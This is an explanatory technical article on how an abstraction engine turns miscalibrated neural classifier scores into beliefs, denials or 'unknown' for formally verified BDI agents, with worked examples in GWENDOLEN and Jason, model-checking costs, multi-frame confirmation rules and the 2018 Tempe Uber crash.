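# Turning neural classifier confidence into discrete agent beliefs when the confidence is miscalibrated

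## What does a verified agent receive from a neural network?

Many autonomous systems, meaning machines or programs that decide and act without direct human intervention, have two parts. A neural network, a statistical model whose parameters come from training on examples, turns camera images or other sensor data into numerical scores for what the data might show. A second program then chooses what to do. In one family of designs, this second program is small and symbolic. It works with facts such as "there is an obstacle", and engineers can prove mathematically that it chooses as they intended. Because the proof starts from facts and the network produces only scores, software between the two parts has to turn a score such as 0.83 into a fact or drop it.

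Work is divided between the agent and the neural network because of a trade-off. In the workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) note that symbolic programs are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned components usually scale better. They still regard the assurance of autonomous systems as an unresolved problem.

In *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, Dennis and Fisher use "verification" for checking that a product matches its specification and "validation" for checking that it meets people's real needs. Formal verification checks a system against its specification by logical proof, and either shows that the system satisfies it or produces an example run that violates it. A proof about the program that makes the agent's decisions is verification in this sense, and it can succeed even when the facts supplied to the program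 are wrong.

### The program that decides

The symbolic half is often a BDI agent, a program organised around beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are facts stored in a belief base, which the program consults. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. These terms come from the philosophy of human action, but here they don't imply mental states. The agent "believes" in an obstacle if its belief base contains the entry `obstacle`. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Louise Dennis describes such beliefs as "possibly incomplete, possibly incorrect" information about the agent and its surroundings.

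A programmer writes the agent's plans in advance. In GWENDOLEN, a BDI programming language, each plan has the form `trigger : guard ← body`. The trigger is an event, typically the arrival of a new goal or a new belief. The guard lists conditions on the agent's beliefs and goals that must hold before the plan can run, and the body lists the steps to carry out. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, use the language for a robot that searches a grid of rubble for a buried person. One of its plans reads:

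`+!leave : { B at(X,Y), B human(X,Y) } ← +found`

If the robot has the goal of leaving, believes it is in square (X,Y) and believes there is a human in that square, it adds the belief `found`. A neighbouring plan has `~B human(X,Y)` in its guard, a condition that holds whenever the belief base contains no entry for a human there. The plan's body then records the square as empty before the robot moves on. So if a sensor misses the person, the robot falsely believes the square is empty, even though the plan works exactly as written.

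To check such programs, Dennis and her coworkers use program model checking, which explores every possible execution of the actual program and tests a logical property on each. Their tool, AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), runs the agent on a special Java virtual machine that saves points where execution could branch, so the checker can return and follow each branch. The method works only if the number of states is finite and small enough to explore. A BDI agent suits it because the agent's choices depend on a limited set of discrete facts, whereas a robot's physical motion has a continuum of states. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) also applies GWENDOLEN and AJPF this way, to the decision-making module of an inspection robot.

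AJPF properties combine temporal operators with operators that describe the agent. The temporal operators are □, which means "at every moment from now on", and ◇, which means "at some moment, now or later". For the agent, **B** marks what it believes, **G** its goals, **I** its intentions and **A** the action it has just taken.

Dennis gives a small example in which an agent steers a vehicle with two plans. One is to stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and the other is to follow a path if it believes there is one. The property to verify is that if the agent believes there is an obstacle, it will try to stop, written □(**B** obstacle → ◇**A** stop). The two possible beliefs give four combinations, and the outcome depends on which plan takes priority.

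| Beliefs received | Stop plan has priority | Path plan has priority |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No plan applies | No plan applies |
| Obstacle only | Stop | Stop |
| Path only | Follow the path | Follow the path |
| Obstacle and path | Stop | Follow the path: property violated |

The wrong priority shows up in only one row, so a tester who tried each belief on its own would pass the faulty program, and the vehicle would drive towards the first obstacle on a visible path. Dennis reports that such errors, where the programmer did not decide what should happen when several events coincide, are typical of what the method finds. It found similar ones in software that Dennis and colleagues had already tested in simulation and on satellite hardware. One gap arose when an agent that had already aborted a manoeuvre learned that a thruster had broken, and the team added plans to cover this case.

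### The network's side

A classifier is a network that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. Its last layer produces one raw number per class, called a logit, which can be positive or negative and has no unit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Suppose a network classifies camera images as "obstacle", "clear floor" or "shadow", and its logits for one image are 3.0, 1.5 and 0.2. Their exponentials are about 20.09, 4.48 and 1.22. Dividing each by their sum, 25.79, gives softmax values of about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The network predicts "obstacle", and its confidence is the softmax value of that class, 0.78.

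The formula does not guarantee that a score of 0.78 means a 78% chance of an obstacle. Doubling all three logits to 6.0, 3.0 and 0.4 keeps the classes in the same order but raises the confidence to 0.95. A network that produced doubled logits for every image would therefore make the same predictions, including the same errors, with higher confidence. For this image, a rule that accepts only scores of 0.9 or more would reject the first network's obstacle prediction and accept the second's.

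Softmax scores also sum to one, so no two classes can both score above 0.5. Dennis's agent must handle an obstacle and a path at the same time. If both were classes in a single softmax, they could never both pass a threshold above 0.5. A designer who wants independent facts needs a separate yes/no score for each.

Azran and Keren (2026), in *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*, show how to get such scores from a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images in text. They ask it a question such as "Is the top shelf clear?" and take the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. The confidence that the shelf is clear is the probability of "Yes" divided by the sum of the two, which is the softmax formula applied to the two words' logits. If "Yes" has probability 0.45 and "No" 0.30, with the rest spread over other words, the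 confidence is 0.45/0.75, or 0.60.

Azran and Keren give the example of a kitchen robot that has to put away milk. Its model is 0.60 confident that the top shelf is clear and 0.95 confident that the bottom shelf is. According to Azran and Keren, most systems accept the answer "Yes" in both cases and plan as though it were true. The robot then treats both shelves as equally clear and may push the milk into a jar hidden on the top shelf. They propose giving the planner a small set of likely situations instead of one. A standard BDI agent has no place for such a set, because its guards test whether a belief is present.

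### The software in between

Dennis observes that the agent rarely, if ever, bases a choice on exact sensor values. A choice may depend on a value reaching a threshold, but another part of the system, the abstraction engine, has to detect this and alert the agent, typically with a binary signal.

Dennis and colleagues built an abstraction engine for satellites flying in formation. The control system works with quantities such as a thruster's fuel pressure of 65.3, while the agent needs facts such as whether a thruster is broken. All sensor information reaches the agent through the engine, which adds facts to a shared set of beliefs and removes them from it. Beliefs can come from sources other than a neural network, such as the line sensors that detect intersections and open paths for the maze robot in *Embedding Autonomous Agents in Resource-Constrained Robotic Platforms* (2026).

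With a classifier as the source, the simplest rule in the abstraction engine would assert `obstacle` whenever the confidence for "obstacle" is at least 0.9. Scores of 0.91 and 0.999 would then give the agent the same belief, and a score of 0.89 would give it none. An engine can also assert an explicit denial, which is different from asserting nothing. The agent never receives the score, the threshold or the image, which all lie outside the program that AJPF checks.

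### What a proof about beliefs covers

The real abstraction engine is absent during verification because AJPF can run only Java programs, not the physical world. Dennis prefers to replace it with an environment that adds and removes beliefs at random. The checker follows every outcome of each random choice. Dennis calls this an unstructured abstraction because it contains no assumptions about how the agent's actions affect the world or the order in which perceptions arrive.

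Checking an agent against every possible combination of inputs can take a lot of computing time. A cruise-control agent with four possible inputs (safe to accelerate, at the speed limit, driver braking, driver accelerating) can receive any of sixteen combinations each time the car takes an action. Checking one property of this agent meant exploring 4,906 states and took about 32 minutes. For the satellite agent, Dennis and colleagues needed 33 states and ten seconds when no thruster could fail, but 16,609 states and well over an hour when any of three could.

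The verified property holds for any network, threshold and abstraction rule, because the checker has already examined every sequence of belief combinations they could deliver to the agent. It holds even if the network is terrible or the abstraction engine chooses beliefs at random. Retraining the network or moving the threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 therefore doesn't require a new proof, as long as the list of possible beliefs stays the same.

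A verification result covers only the combinations of inputs that the checker tried, and in practice it often has not tried them all. To keep the satellite problem manageable, Dennis and colleagues verified one property with only the x thruster able to break. That result does not cover an abstraction engine that reports a fault in the y thruster, rightly or wrongly. They list the inputs supplied for each property, so a reader can see the restriction. Developers may also exclude combinations they consider impossible, such as braking and accelerating together, but each exclusion is an assumption that someone has to monitor in operation. The satellite model also assumes that reasoning takes no time, so beliefs can change only when the agent acts. It does not cover an alert that arrives while the agent is reasoning.

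The same generality also limits what the proof can guarantee. If a network never reports an obstacle, the agent never believes there is one. The property "if it believes there is an obstacle, it will try to stop" is then true on every run, even though the vehicle hits every obstacle in its path. A proof that holds for this network therefore cannot guarantee that the vehicle stops for obstacles.

Written out, the gap is one line wide:

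- Proved by model checking: □(**B** obstacle → ◇**A** stop)
- Needed from perception: □(obstacle → **B** obstacle)
- Conclusion: □(obstacle → ◇**A** stop)

Here `obstacle` without **B** means that there is an obstacle in the world. The missing premise is that whenever there is an obstacle, the agent believes there is one. This premise rules out missed obstacles but not false alarms. A network that constantly reported obstacles would satisfy it, and the vehicle would be safe but useless. Showing that the vehicle stops only when it should also requires the converse, that whenever the agent believes there is an obstacle, there is one.

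Even then, the conclusion is only that the agent issues the command to stop. Showing that the vehicle stops requires a further premise about the brakes and the control system. ◇ also means only "eventually", so the formula can be true even if the agent forms the belief too late to avoid hitting a wall. AJPF's language cannot express time limits, so Dennis and her coworkers used a different model checker, UppAal, to show that cars joining a motorway convoy complete the manoeuvre in time.

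Dennis and colleagues assume, in a premise called `correct_sensors`, that their rescue robot believes a human is in view exactly when the two share a square. A second premise, `correct_movement`, is that the robot's beliefs about its own position also match the facts exactly. Model checking had shown that the robot either believes it sees a human or, according to its beliefs about its position, visits every square. Together with the two premises and the assumption that the human stays put, this implies that the robot eventually finds the human. An automatic prover confirmed this for a three-by-three grid. The argument uses both directions of `correct_sensors`, one to ensure that the robot notices the human when it arrives and the other to ensure that a reported sighting is real.

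All of this follows from the method's stated aim, which is to show that the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe, and to state every assumption about the world in the theorem rather than leave it hidden in the details of a simulation. That aim is sensible when the agent replaces a human operator and the question is whether it would decide as the operator would, given the same information. But `correct_sensors` is an all-or-nothing premise. It is false whether a classifier misses one obstacle in a thousand or half of them, and in either case the theorem gives no guarantee about the world. Dennis and colleagues see the same difficulty with their assumption that a satellite's manoeuvres always succeed, and suggest combining model checking with probabilistic results to estimate how reliable the agent is likely to be.

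### How common the arrangement is

Few published BDI agents use learned perception. In *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, Agiollo and Omicini (2025) surveyed 98 papers that combine machine learning with BDI or similar agents. Of these, 81 use it to represent beliefs, to plan or to do both. Only eight appear in their table of learned sensing, an area they call "underexplored". Three of the eight hold beliefs in an established agent programming language, two in Jason and one in GOAL, while the others hold them as text or vectors of numbers. None uses GWENDOLEN. Another system, which the survey lists under belief revision, comes closest to the arrangement described above. It feeds a network's output to the agent as a belief that determines which plans can run.

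The count covers only the first five pages of results for each search and leaves out the large literature on object detection that never mentions agents. It measures how often researchers have written about the connection, and an engineer could well have built one without publishing it. Agiollo and Omicini call turning a network's outputs into reliable beliefs "non-trivial" because networks can be unreliable or overconfident. They found no framework that supports advanced learned sensing in the popular agent languages.

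*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design for safety-critical systems, not yet implemented at the time, in which a BDI agent makes a robot's high-level decisions and neural networks do narrower jobs such as classifying images. In the paper's example, a rover patrolling a nuclear waste store interprets its sensor data as showing an obstacle on the way to one waypoint, so it heads for another. If asked why, it would answer that its sensors show an obstacle ahead. If there is no obstacle, this explanation still accurately describes the agent's reasoning, but it is wrong about the room. The paper suggests also showing the operator a picture of the supposed obstacle, which would give them a chance to catch the error.

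A recent robot system from outside the BDI tradition passes more of the perceptual uncertainty to its checker. In *LEAP*, by Fan, Hu and colleagues (2026), a language model uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, to specify which actions would be valid for a task. Perceived quantities enter as ranges, such as 0.32 to 0.40 kg for a cup's mass. Before the robot moves, a checker tests the chosen action against every stated constraint for all values in those ranges. On three real tabletop tasks, the system completed 13 of 15 attempts, against 5 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra steering the arm directly. Ranges leave more room for error than bare facts, but Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not cover whether the true scene lies within them.

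## How does a score become a belief, a denial or "unknown"?

Suppose the obstacle classifier gives an image the logits 3.4 for "obstacle", 1.4 for "clear floor" and 0.2 for "shadow". Softmax turns them into 0.85, 0.12 and 0.03. The rule that the abstraction engine applies to these three numbers determines whether the agent believes there is an obstacle.

### Five cutting rules

Write $p_c$ for the score of class $c$, and $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ for the highest and second-highest scores. The simplest rule asserts the top class:

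$$\text{assert } c \text{ if } p_c = p_{(1)}$$

This rule never returns "unknown". With three classes, the top class may score barely more than one third, and the agent still receives the same belief as it would at a score of 0.99. For the image above, the engine asserts `obstacle`.

A threshold $t$ allows the engine to assert nothing when the score is low:

$$\text{assert } c \text{ if } p_c \ge t$$

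With $t = 0.9$, no class qualifies and the agent receives nothing.

The same rule works for scores other than softmax values. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a distance. A pretrained vision network turns each camera image into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar scenes lie close together. The predicate "object not grasped" is true if the current image's vector lies within 0.409 of the nearest reference image's vector. In the paper's example, the distances over four frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the predicate is true for three frames and false in the fourth, where a robot's gripper has hold of the object. The final rise of 0.024 flipped the predicate, although the first rise, of 0.047, had not. The method also records how far each distance is from the threshold,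 so a monitor can track the gap as it shrinks.

With two thresholds, the engine can issue denials as well. It runs this test once for each class:

```
if p ≥ t_high:     assert c
else if p ≤ t_low: assert not_c
else:              assert neither
```

With thresholds of 0.9 for belief and 0.1 for denial, "obstacle" and "clear floor" (0.12) both fall in between. Only "shadow", at 0.03, is low enough to deny, so the agent learns only that it isn't looking at a shadow. An engine using the top-class rule could also deny every class except the top one, but it would then deny a class that scored 0.49 because another scored 0.51.

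A margin rule looks at how far the winner is ahead of the runner-up:

$$\text{assert } c \text{ if } p_c = p_{(1)} \text{ and } p_{(1)} - p_{(2)} \ge m$$

Here the margin is 0.85 − 0.12 = 0.73, so with $m = 0.5$ the engine asserts `obstacle`. If there are only two classes, their scores sum to one and the margin equals $2p_{(1)} - 1$, so requiring a margin of 0.5 is the same as requiring a top score of 0.75. With three classes, the two rules can give different results. The scores 0.55, 0.44 and 0.01 have the same top value as 0.55, 0.23 and 0.22, but the margins are 0.11 and 0.32. A margin rule with $m = 0.3$ rejects the first image, which the network nearly assigned to another class, and accepts the second, where the remaining score is split between two classes.

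The last rule changes the network as well as the engine. Developers add an output for "none of these" and train it on images that show none of the listed classes. The engine then asserts the top class unless "none of these" scores highest, in which case the outcome is "unknown". Suppose the three old logits stay as they were and the new one is 2.0. The scores become 0.70, 0.10 and 0.03, with 0.17 for "none of these", and the engine asserts `obstacle`. If the new logit is 4.0, "none of these" scores highest at 0.61 and the outcome is "unknown". The extra class lowers every other score, so a threshold chosen for the old network doesn't carry over to the new one.

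| Rule | Setting | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Top class | – | `obstacle` |
| One threshold | 0.9 | Nothing |
| Two thresholds | 0.9 and 0.1 | Denial of "shadow" |
| Margin | 0.5 | `obstacle` |
| "None of these" class | New logit 2.0 | `obstacle` |
| "None of these" class | New logit 4.0 | Nothing |

All these settings are illustrative. Sensible values depend on what a missed obstacle and a false alarm each cost.

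### Absence and denial in the agent program

In three rows of the table, the agent receives no belief about the obstacle either way. Its next action depends on which kind of negation the programmer used in the plans. Agent languages have two kinds, which are easy to confuse.

Negation as failure, also called default negation, is true when the belief base does not contain a fact and the agent cannot derive it. *Strong and Explicit Negation in Non-Monotonic Reasoning and Logic Programming*, by Alferes, Pereira and Przymusinski, describes default negation as something a program assumes when it lacks sufficient evidence to the contrary. Strong negation is true only when the belief base contains a denial of that fact.

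Jason, an interpreter for an extended version of the agent language AgentSpeak, has one symbol for negation as failure (`not`) and another for strong negation (`~`), which expresses a denial. The original AgentSpeak allowed only `not` in the conditions of a plan. Bordini and Hübner (2007), in *Jason*, list strong negation among the features they added. GWENDOLEN has no symbol for strong negation, so a programmer writes a denial as a predicate of its own, such as `no_rubble` in a tutorial program about a robot that looks for rubble (Dennis, 2024, *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024*).

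| Meaning | GWENDOLEN | Jason |
|---|---|---|
| Believes there is an obstacle | `B obstacle` | `obstacle` |
| Has no belief that there is one | `~B obstacle` | `not obstacle` |
| Believes there is none | `B no_obstacle` | `~obstacle` |
| Has neither belief | `~B obstacle, ~B no_obstacle` | `not obstacle & not ~obstacle` |

The tilde stands for absence in GWENDOLEN and for denial in Jason, so keeping it when moving a plan from one language to the other changes the plan's meaning. Neither language rules out contradictions. GWENDOLEN treats `obstacle` and `no_obstacle` as unrelated words, and a Jason belief base can hold both `obstacle` and `~obstacle` unless someone writes code to prevent it.

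To go from "no belief in an obstacle" to "no obstacle", an agent needs the closed-world assumption. *Complete Knowledge Assumption* explains that a fact then counts as false whenever the agent fails to derive it, whereas under an open-world assumption the fact could still be true. *Philosophy, Computing, and Artificial Intelligence* quotes the logician Robert Kowalski, who considers the step justified if we have all the positive information there is to have. In that page's example, a traveller sees no 10:00 flight among the listed departures and concludes that there isn't one. The conclusion is justified because airports list all their flights. An engine with a threshold of 0.9 is designed to leave out every obstacle that scores lower, so an agent that takes a missing belief to mean "no obstacle" is relying on a closed-world assumption that the design makes false.

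### An obstacle that scores 0.85

Consider a vehicle about to cross a stretch of floor, with these two GWENDOLEN plans:

```
+!cross [perform] : {B obstacle}  <- stop;
+!cross [perform] : {~B obstacle} <- drive_on;
```

If the camera shows a real obstacle and the network gives it a score of 0.85, an engine with a threshold of 0.9 asserts no belief. The guard `~B obstacle` is then true, so the agent keeps driving and hits the obstacle. Every component has still met its specification. The network ranked the right class first, the engine withheld a belief that scored below its threshold, and the verified stopping property holds because it only requires the agent to stop when it believes there is an obstacle.

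The plain top-class rule would have stopped the vehicle. Raising the threshold to 0.9 to be more careful about beliefs makes the vehicle less cautious around obstacles, because the second plan lets it drive whenever a belief is withheld. If the guard had required a belief that the floor is clear, a higher threshold for that belief would have made the vehicle more cautious. Whether a high threshold is safer therefore depends on how the guards are written.

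A belief can be absent for reasons other than a low score. For example, `~B obstacle` is true if the camera's cable has come loose. In the first moments after start-up, it can also be true of an obstacle that scored 0.99, because standard GWENDOLEN takes two turns of its reasoning cycle to turn a perception into a belief. Dennis warns in the manual that an agent may look for a plan before it has processed what it has just perceived, and suggests adding a `do_nothing` action to gain time.

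One fix is to have the vehicle drive on only if the agent believes there is no obstacle. The guard of the second plan becomes `{B no_obstacle}`, or `~obstacle` in Jason, and the engine asserts this denial only when the obstacle score is at most 0.1. At a score of 0.85, neither plan now applies, so the vehicle receives no command to drive on or to stop. According to the manual, a GWENDOLEN agent with no applicable plan for a goal keeps cycling in search of one. If the vehicle was already moving, its control system may continue to carry out the last command.

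So the unknown case needs a plan of its own:

```
+!cross [perform] : {B obstacle}    <- stop;
+!cross [perform] : {B no_obstacle} <- drive_on;
+!cross [perform] : {~B obstacle, ~B no_obstacle}
                    <- slow_down, look_again, +!cross [perform];
```

At 0.85 the agent slows down, takes another image and tries again. If it holds both beliefs, it will stop, because GWENDOLEN chooses the first applicable plan by default and the plan for stopping comes first.

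Another option is an explicit atom such as `obstacle_unknown`, which the engine asserts whenever the score lies in the band. Adding this atom can trigger a plan, so the agent can react to doubt immediately, even when it has no goal that leads it to check. The atom also lets the agent distinguish an inconclusive score from a missing report, which the third plan above treats alike. If all three atoms are missing, no report has arrived, and looking again won't help if the camera has failed. However, the engine has to remove the old atom every time it adds a new one.

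In *Employing Agent Beliefs during Fault Diagnosis for IEC 61499 Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dowdeswell, Sinha and colleagues (2020) built BDI agents whose beliefs can each be true, false or undetermined. The agents look for faults in the software that controls a building's heating and cooling. An agent feeds test values to each component in turn and updates its belief about that component based on the result. It usually cannot test a sensor directly, so its belief about the temperature sensor starts as undetermined. If everything else passes, the agent reports that the sensor may be faulty. In general, it reports any belief it could not verify as a possible fault, with a lower implied probability. An undetermined belief therefore leads to a warning, whereas the vehicle's first program would have treated it as a sign that nothing was wrong.

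A belief can instead include its probability, for example as the Jason annotation `obstacle[degOfCert(0.85)]`, but then each plan that uses the belief has to apply a threshold.

### What the third value does to the proof

If each of $n$ facts is either present or absent, the model checker has $2^n$ combinations to try each time the agent takes in new beliefs. If each fact can be asserted, denied or unknown, there are $3^n$. For the cruise-control agent, which has four inputs, the number rises from 16 to 81. With ten inputs it would rise from 1,024 to 59,049.

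These are the branches at a single step. Over three steps, four two-valued inputs allow 4,096 sequences, and four three-valued inputs allow 531,441. The checker does less work than these numbers suggest because it does not explore a state it has already visited. How much less depends on the program. If no guard distinguishes a denial from an absence, many of the branches added by the third value lead back to the same few states.

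A careless encoding adds more combinations to verify than the third value itself does. In the verification environments that Dennis describes in the manual, a random true-or-false choice decides whether the agent receives each belief. A programmer who adds `no_obstacle` to the list in the same way gets four combinations for the belief and its denial, including one where the agent believes both. Four such pairs make 256 combinations. The framework can also choose randomly among integers, so the programmer can instead make one three-way choice per fact, which excludes the contradiction and gives 81 combinations for four facts.

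The proof then assumes that the engine never asserts both `obstacle` and `no_obstacle`. This holds within a single frame, since no score is both at least 0.9 and at most 0.1. It can fail across frames if the engine adds `obstacle` without removing `no_obstacle` from the previous frame, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

Dennis has measured how much such exclusions can reduce the work of checking an agent. The check of the cruise-control agent assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once. These assumptions reduced the check to 1,677 states, about a third of the original number, and to a little over eight minutes, about a quarter of the original time. The researchers then removed a safeguard from the agent, so that it was wrong in general but still correct under these assumptions. They ran it in a simulator with a driver who accelerated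 at will, alongside a runtime monitor, which is a program that watches a running system for violations. The monitor raised a warning. The same kind of monitor could watch for `obstacle` and `no_obstacle` occurring together.

The third value can also prevent the agent from making progress. With the original two plans, every attempt to cross ends in `stop` or `drive_on`. Once there is a plan for the unknown case, the checker finds a run on which the vehicle keeps slowing down and looking again forever. A property such as "the agent eventually believes it is safe" also fails in an environment that chooses beliefs at random, because the engine can report "unknown" at every step. This property would fail with two values as well, since the engine could report an obstacle at every step.

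The usual remedy is to prove a conditional statement. Dennis's manual gives the example of a car that is supposed to finish a manoeuvre after reaching the speed limit. In the random environment it may accelerate for ever without believing that it has got there, so the provable property is:

$$\Box(\mathbf{A}\,\text{accelerate} \rightarrow \Diamond\mathbf{B}\,\text{at\_speed\_limit}) \rightarrow \Diamond\mathbf{A}\,\text{finished}$$

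In words, if accelerating is always followed at some point by the belief that the car is at the limit, the car will finish. The corresponding premise for the vehicle is that looking again always leads, sooner or later, to `obstacle` or `no_obstacle`:

$$\Box(\mathbf{A}\,\text{look\_again} \rightarrow \Diamond(\mathbf{B}\,\text{obstacle} \vee \mathbf{B}\,\text{no\_obstacle}))$$

This claim about the network and the scene can easily be false. If the vehicle has stopped in front of a puddle that scores 0.5, the next image will look much like the last and score about the same.

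A run of endless bad luck has probability zero if each step is a fresh chance, as in one of the manual's examples. A robot searches for a human who wanders at random over a grid, moving with fixed probabilities at every step. Although there is a run on which they never meet, the probabilistic model checker Prism computes a probability of 1 that the robot finds the human. This reasoning does not apply to the puddle, where another attempt is not a fresh chance. A more dependable solution is to count the attempts inside the agent and call an operator after, say, the fifth. The vehicle then always reaches some outcome, whatever the network does, although the counter adds states of its own.

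If a belief can start out unknown, an agent that reacts to losing it needs another plan for when it never held the belief. Dennis's cruise-control agent begins its braking behaviour when it loses the belief `safe`, so the behaviour never starts on a run where the agent never had that belief. The property that Dennis verified therefore applies only to runs on which the car believes at some point that it is safe.

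### From one frame to the next

A camera delivers many images a second, and the score for the same obstacle varies from one to the next, so the engine needs a rule for dropping beliefs as well as for adding them.

In standard GWENDOLEN, each time the agent perceives, it automatically compares the current reports with its beliefs and starts removing any belief that came from perception but is no longer reported. One frame at 0.88 between two at 0.93 is therefore enough to delete `obstacle`, and if the agent checks a plan's guard in that interval, it will find the belief absent.

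Beliefs that the agent adds for itself last longer than those it gets from perception. Like the rescue robot, the rubble robot in Dennis's manual records a square as empty when it has no belief that anything is there. It does this by adding `no_rubble(X,Y)`. Because this belief did not come from perception, later perceptions do not remove it. The robot visits only squares it has not marked this way, so one missed detection rules out a square for the rest of the search.

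In EASS, a variant of GWENDOLEN for physical systems, the abstraction engine is by contrast a small agent program itself, and a fact stays in the shared beliefs until something removes it. In the manual's example, one plan adds the belief `at_speed_limit` when a car's speed is above the limit, and another removes it when the speed is below. If the speed equals the limit, neither plan applies and the belief stays as it was.

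Engineers widen that gap deliberately and call the result hysteresis. The engine uses a higher threshold to add a belief than to remove it:

```
if obstacle not believed and p ≥ 0.9: add obstacle
if obstacle believed and p < 0.7:     remove obstacle
```

Suppose that six successive frames score 0.93, 0.88, 0.91, 0.85, 0.72 and 0.64. With a single threshold of 0.9, the belief appears, vanishes, returns and vanishes again. With separate thresholds for adding and dropping the belief, it appears once and lasts until the final frame. Under the two-threshold rule for denials, a score of 0.85 meant "unknown", but under hysteresis it leaves the current state unchanged. An obstacle that has already reached 0.9 keeps its belief at 0.85, and one that has never scored higher than 0.85 gets none. Hysteresis would therefore not have saved the vehicle in the earlier example if the obstacle never scored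 above 0.85.

A k-of-n rule combines several frames instead. The engine asserts a belief if at least $k$ of the last $n$ frames passed the threshold. If each frame detects a real obstacle with probability $q$, independently of the others, the rule detects it with probability

$$P = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} q^j (1-q)^{n-j}$$

The same formula gives the false-alarm rate if $q$ is the probability that a frame without an obstacle passes the threshold. Take a network that detects an obstacle in 80% of frames and raises a false alarm in 5% of empty ones:

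| Frames required out of 5 | Obstacle detected | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9997 | 0.226 |
| 2 | 0.993 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.942 | 0.0012 |
| 4 | 0.737 | 0.00003 |
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.0000003 |

Requiring three frames out of five reduces misses from 20% to about 6% and false alarms from one frame in 20 to about one in 860. In an hour over empty floor at ten frames a second (36,000 frames), the single-frame rule would assert a false obstacle in about 1,800 frames and the three-of-five rule in about 42.

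These figures hold only if errors in different frames are independent, which is doubtful because neighbouring frames show the same object in the same light from nearly the same angle. Suppose that one obstacle in ten is of a kind the network never recognises, and that it detects the others in 89% of frames. The average detection rate per frame is still 80%, but three-of-five now detects only 89% of obstacles, not 94%, because more frames don't help it detect the first kind. The effect on false alarms is much larger. If 4% of empty scenes contain a stain that the network always mistakes for an obstacle, and the remaining false alarms are random, the rate per frame can still be 5%. The three-of-five rate is then about 4%, more than thirty times what the formula predicts. The same doubt about repeated camera readings applies to TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway.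 An engineer using the formula should measure how often the rule itself fails on recorded sequences, as well as how often single frames do.

The best $k$ also depends on what the belief is for. Dowdeswell and colleagues simulated a faulty temperature converter that sometimes gave random readings between 70 and 80°F. Some diagnostic sessions missed the fault, but their system identified it as intermittent by comparing several sessions. A majority rule could have classified the converter as healthy, but if a component should never fail a test, one failure in five is enough to justify believing that it is faulty.

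Confirmation also takes time. At ten frames a second, the three-of-five rule cannot confirm an obstacle until at least 0.2 seconds after the first frame that shows it. A car travelling at 45 mph covers four metres in that time.

### Changing labels in the Tempe crash

To count frames, an engine has to know that the object in this frame is the one from the last. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows what can happen when that knowledge depends on the class label. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car under the control of Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. From then on the system's classification kept changing:

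| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane and static, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

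The system predicted where an object would go from its previous positions and the typical goal of its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. Whenever the class changed, the system stopped using the earlier positions, even though the sensors had followed the woman's movement across the road throughout. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the system predicted that she would travel along the lane beside the car. It never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, its design made no allowance for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

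The class "other" was this system's version of "none of these". The system assigned no goal to objects in that class, treated them as static, and counted them as possible obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path. Like the guard `~B obstacle`, this applied an assumption that favoured driving on to unidentified objects.

The system recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to stop. At 3.9 seconds before the impact, the car had been about 74 metres away. It needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph within Uber's limits on automatic braking, so it could have stopped if the system had predicted the pedestrian's path by then. After recognising the danger, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. Uber had introduced this delay because it was worried about false alarms, which is the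 usual reason for a confirmation rule, but the delay took up most of the remaining time. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed to the crash, so the changing labels are only part of the explanation.

After the crash, Uber changed the software so that an object keeps its tracking history when its class changes. Uber's system was not a BDI agent, but a BDI programmer can similarly store an object's movement and its class as separate beliefs. If the only belief about the woman is `vehicle(o7)`, the agent loses everything it knew about object 7 when the engine replaces this with `other(o7)`. If the engine instead asserts `object(o7)` and `moving_into_path(o7)` from the tracked positions and puts the label in `class(o7,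 bicycle)`, the label can change in every frame while the plan that brakes for `moving_into_path(o7)` still applies. A three-of-five rule for "bicycle" fails if the label keeps alternating, but the same rule for "something is moving into the car's path" can count every frame in which the tracker detects that movement, whatever the label.

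## Where should the threshold be set?

A symmetric pair of cut-offs, such as 0.9 for asserting an obstacle and 0.1 for denying one, makes sense only if hitting an obstacle is no worse than stopping unnecessarily. An engineer who can quantify how bad each mistake is can calculate the cut-offs if the network's scores are true probabilities. If they aren't, the engineer can still choose a threshold by counting errors on labelled images.

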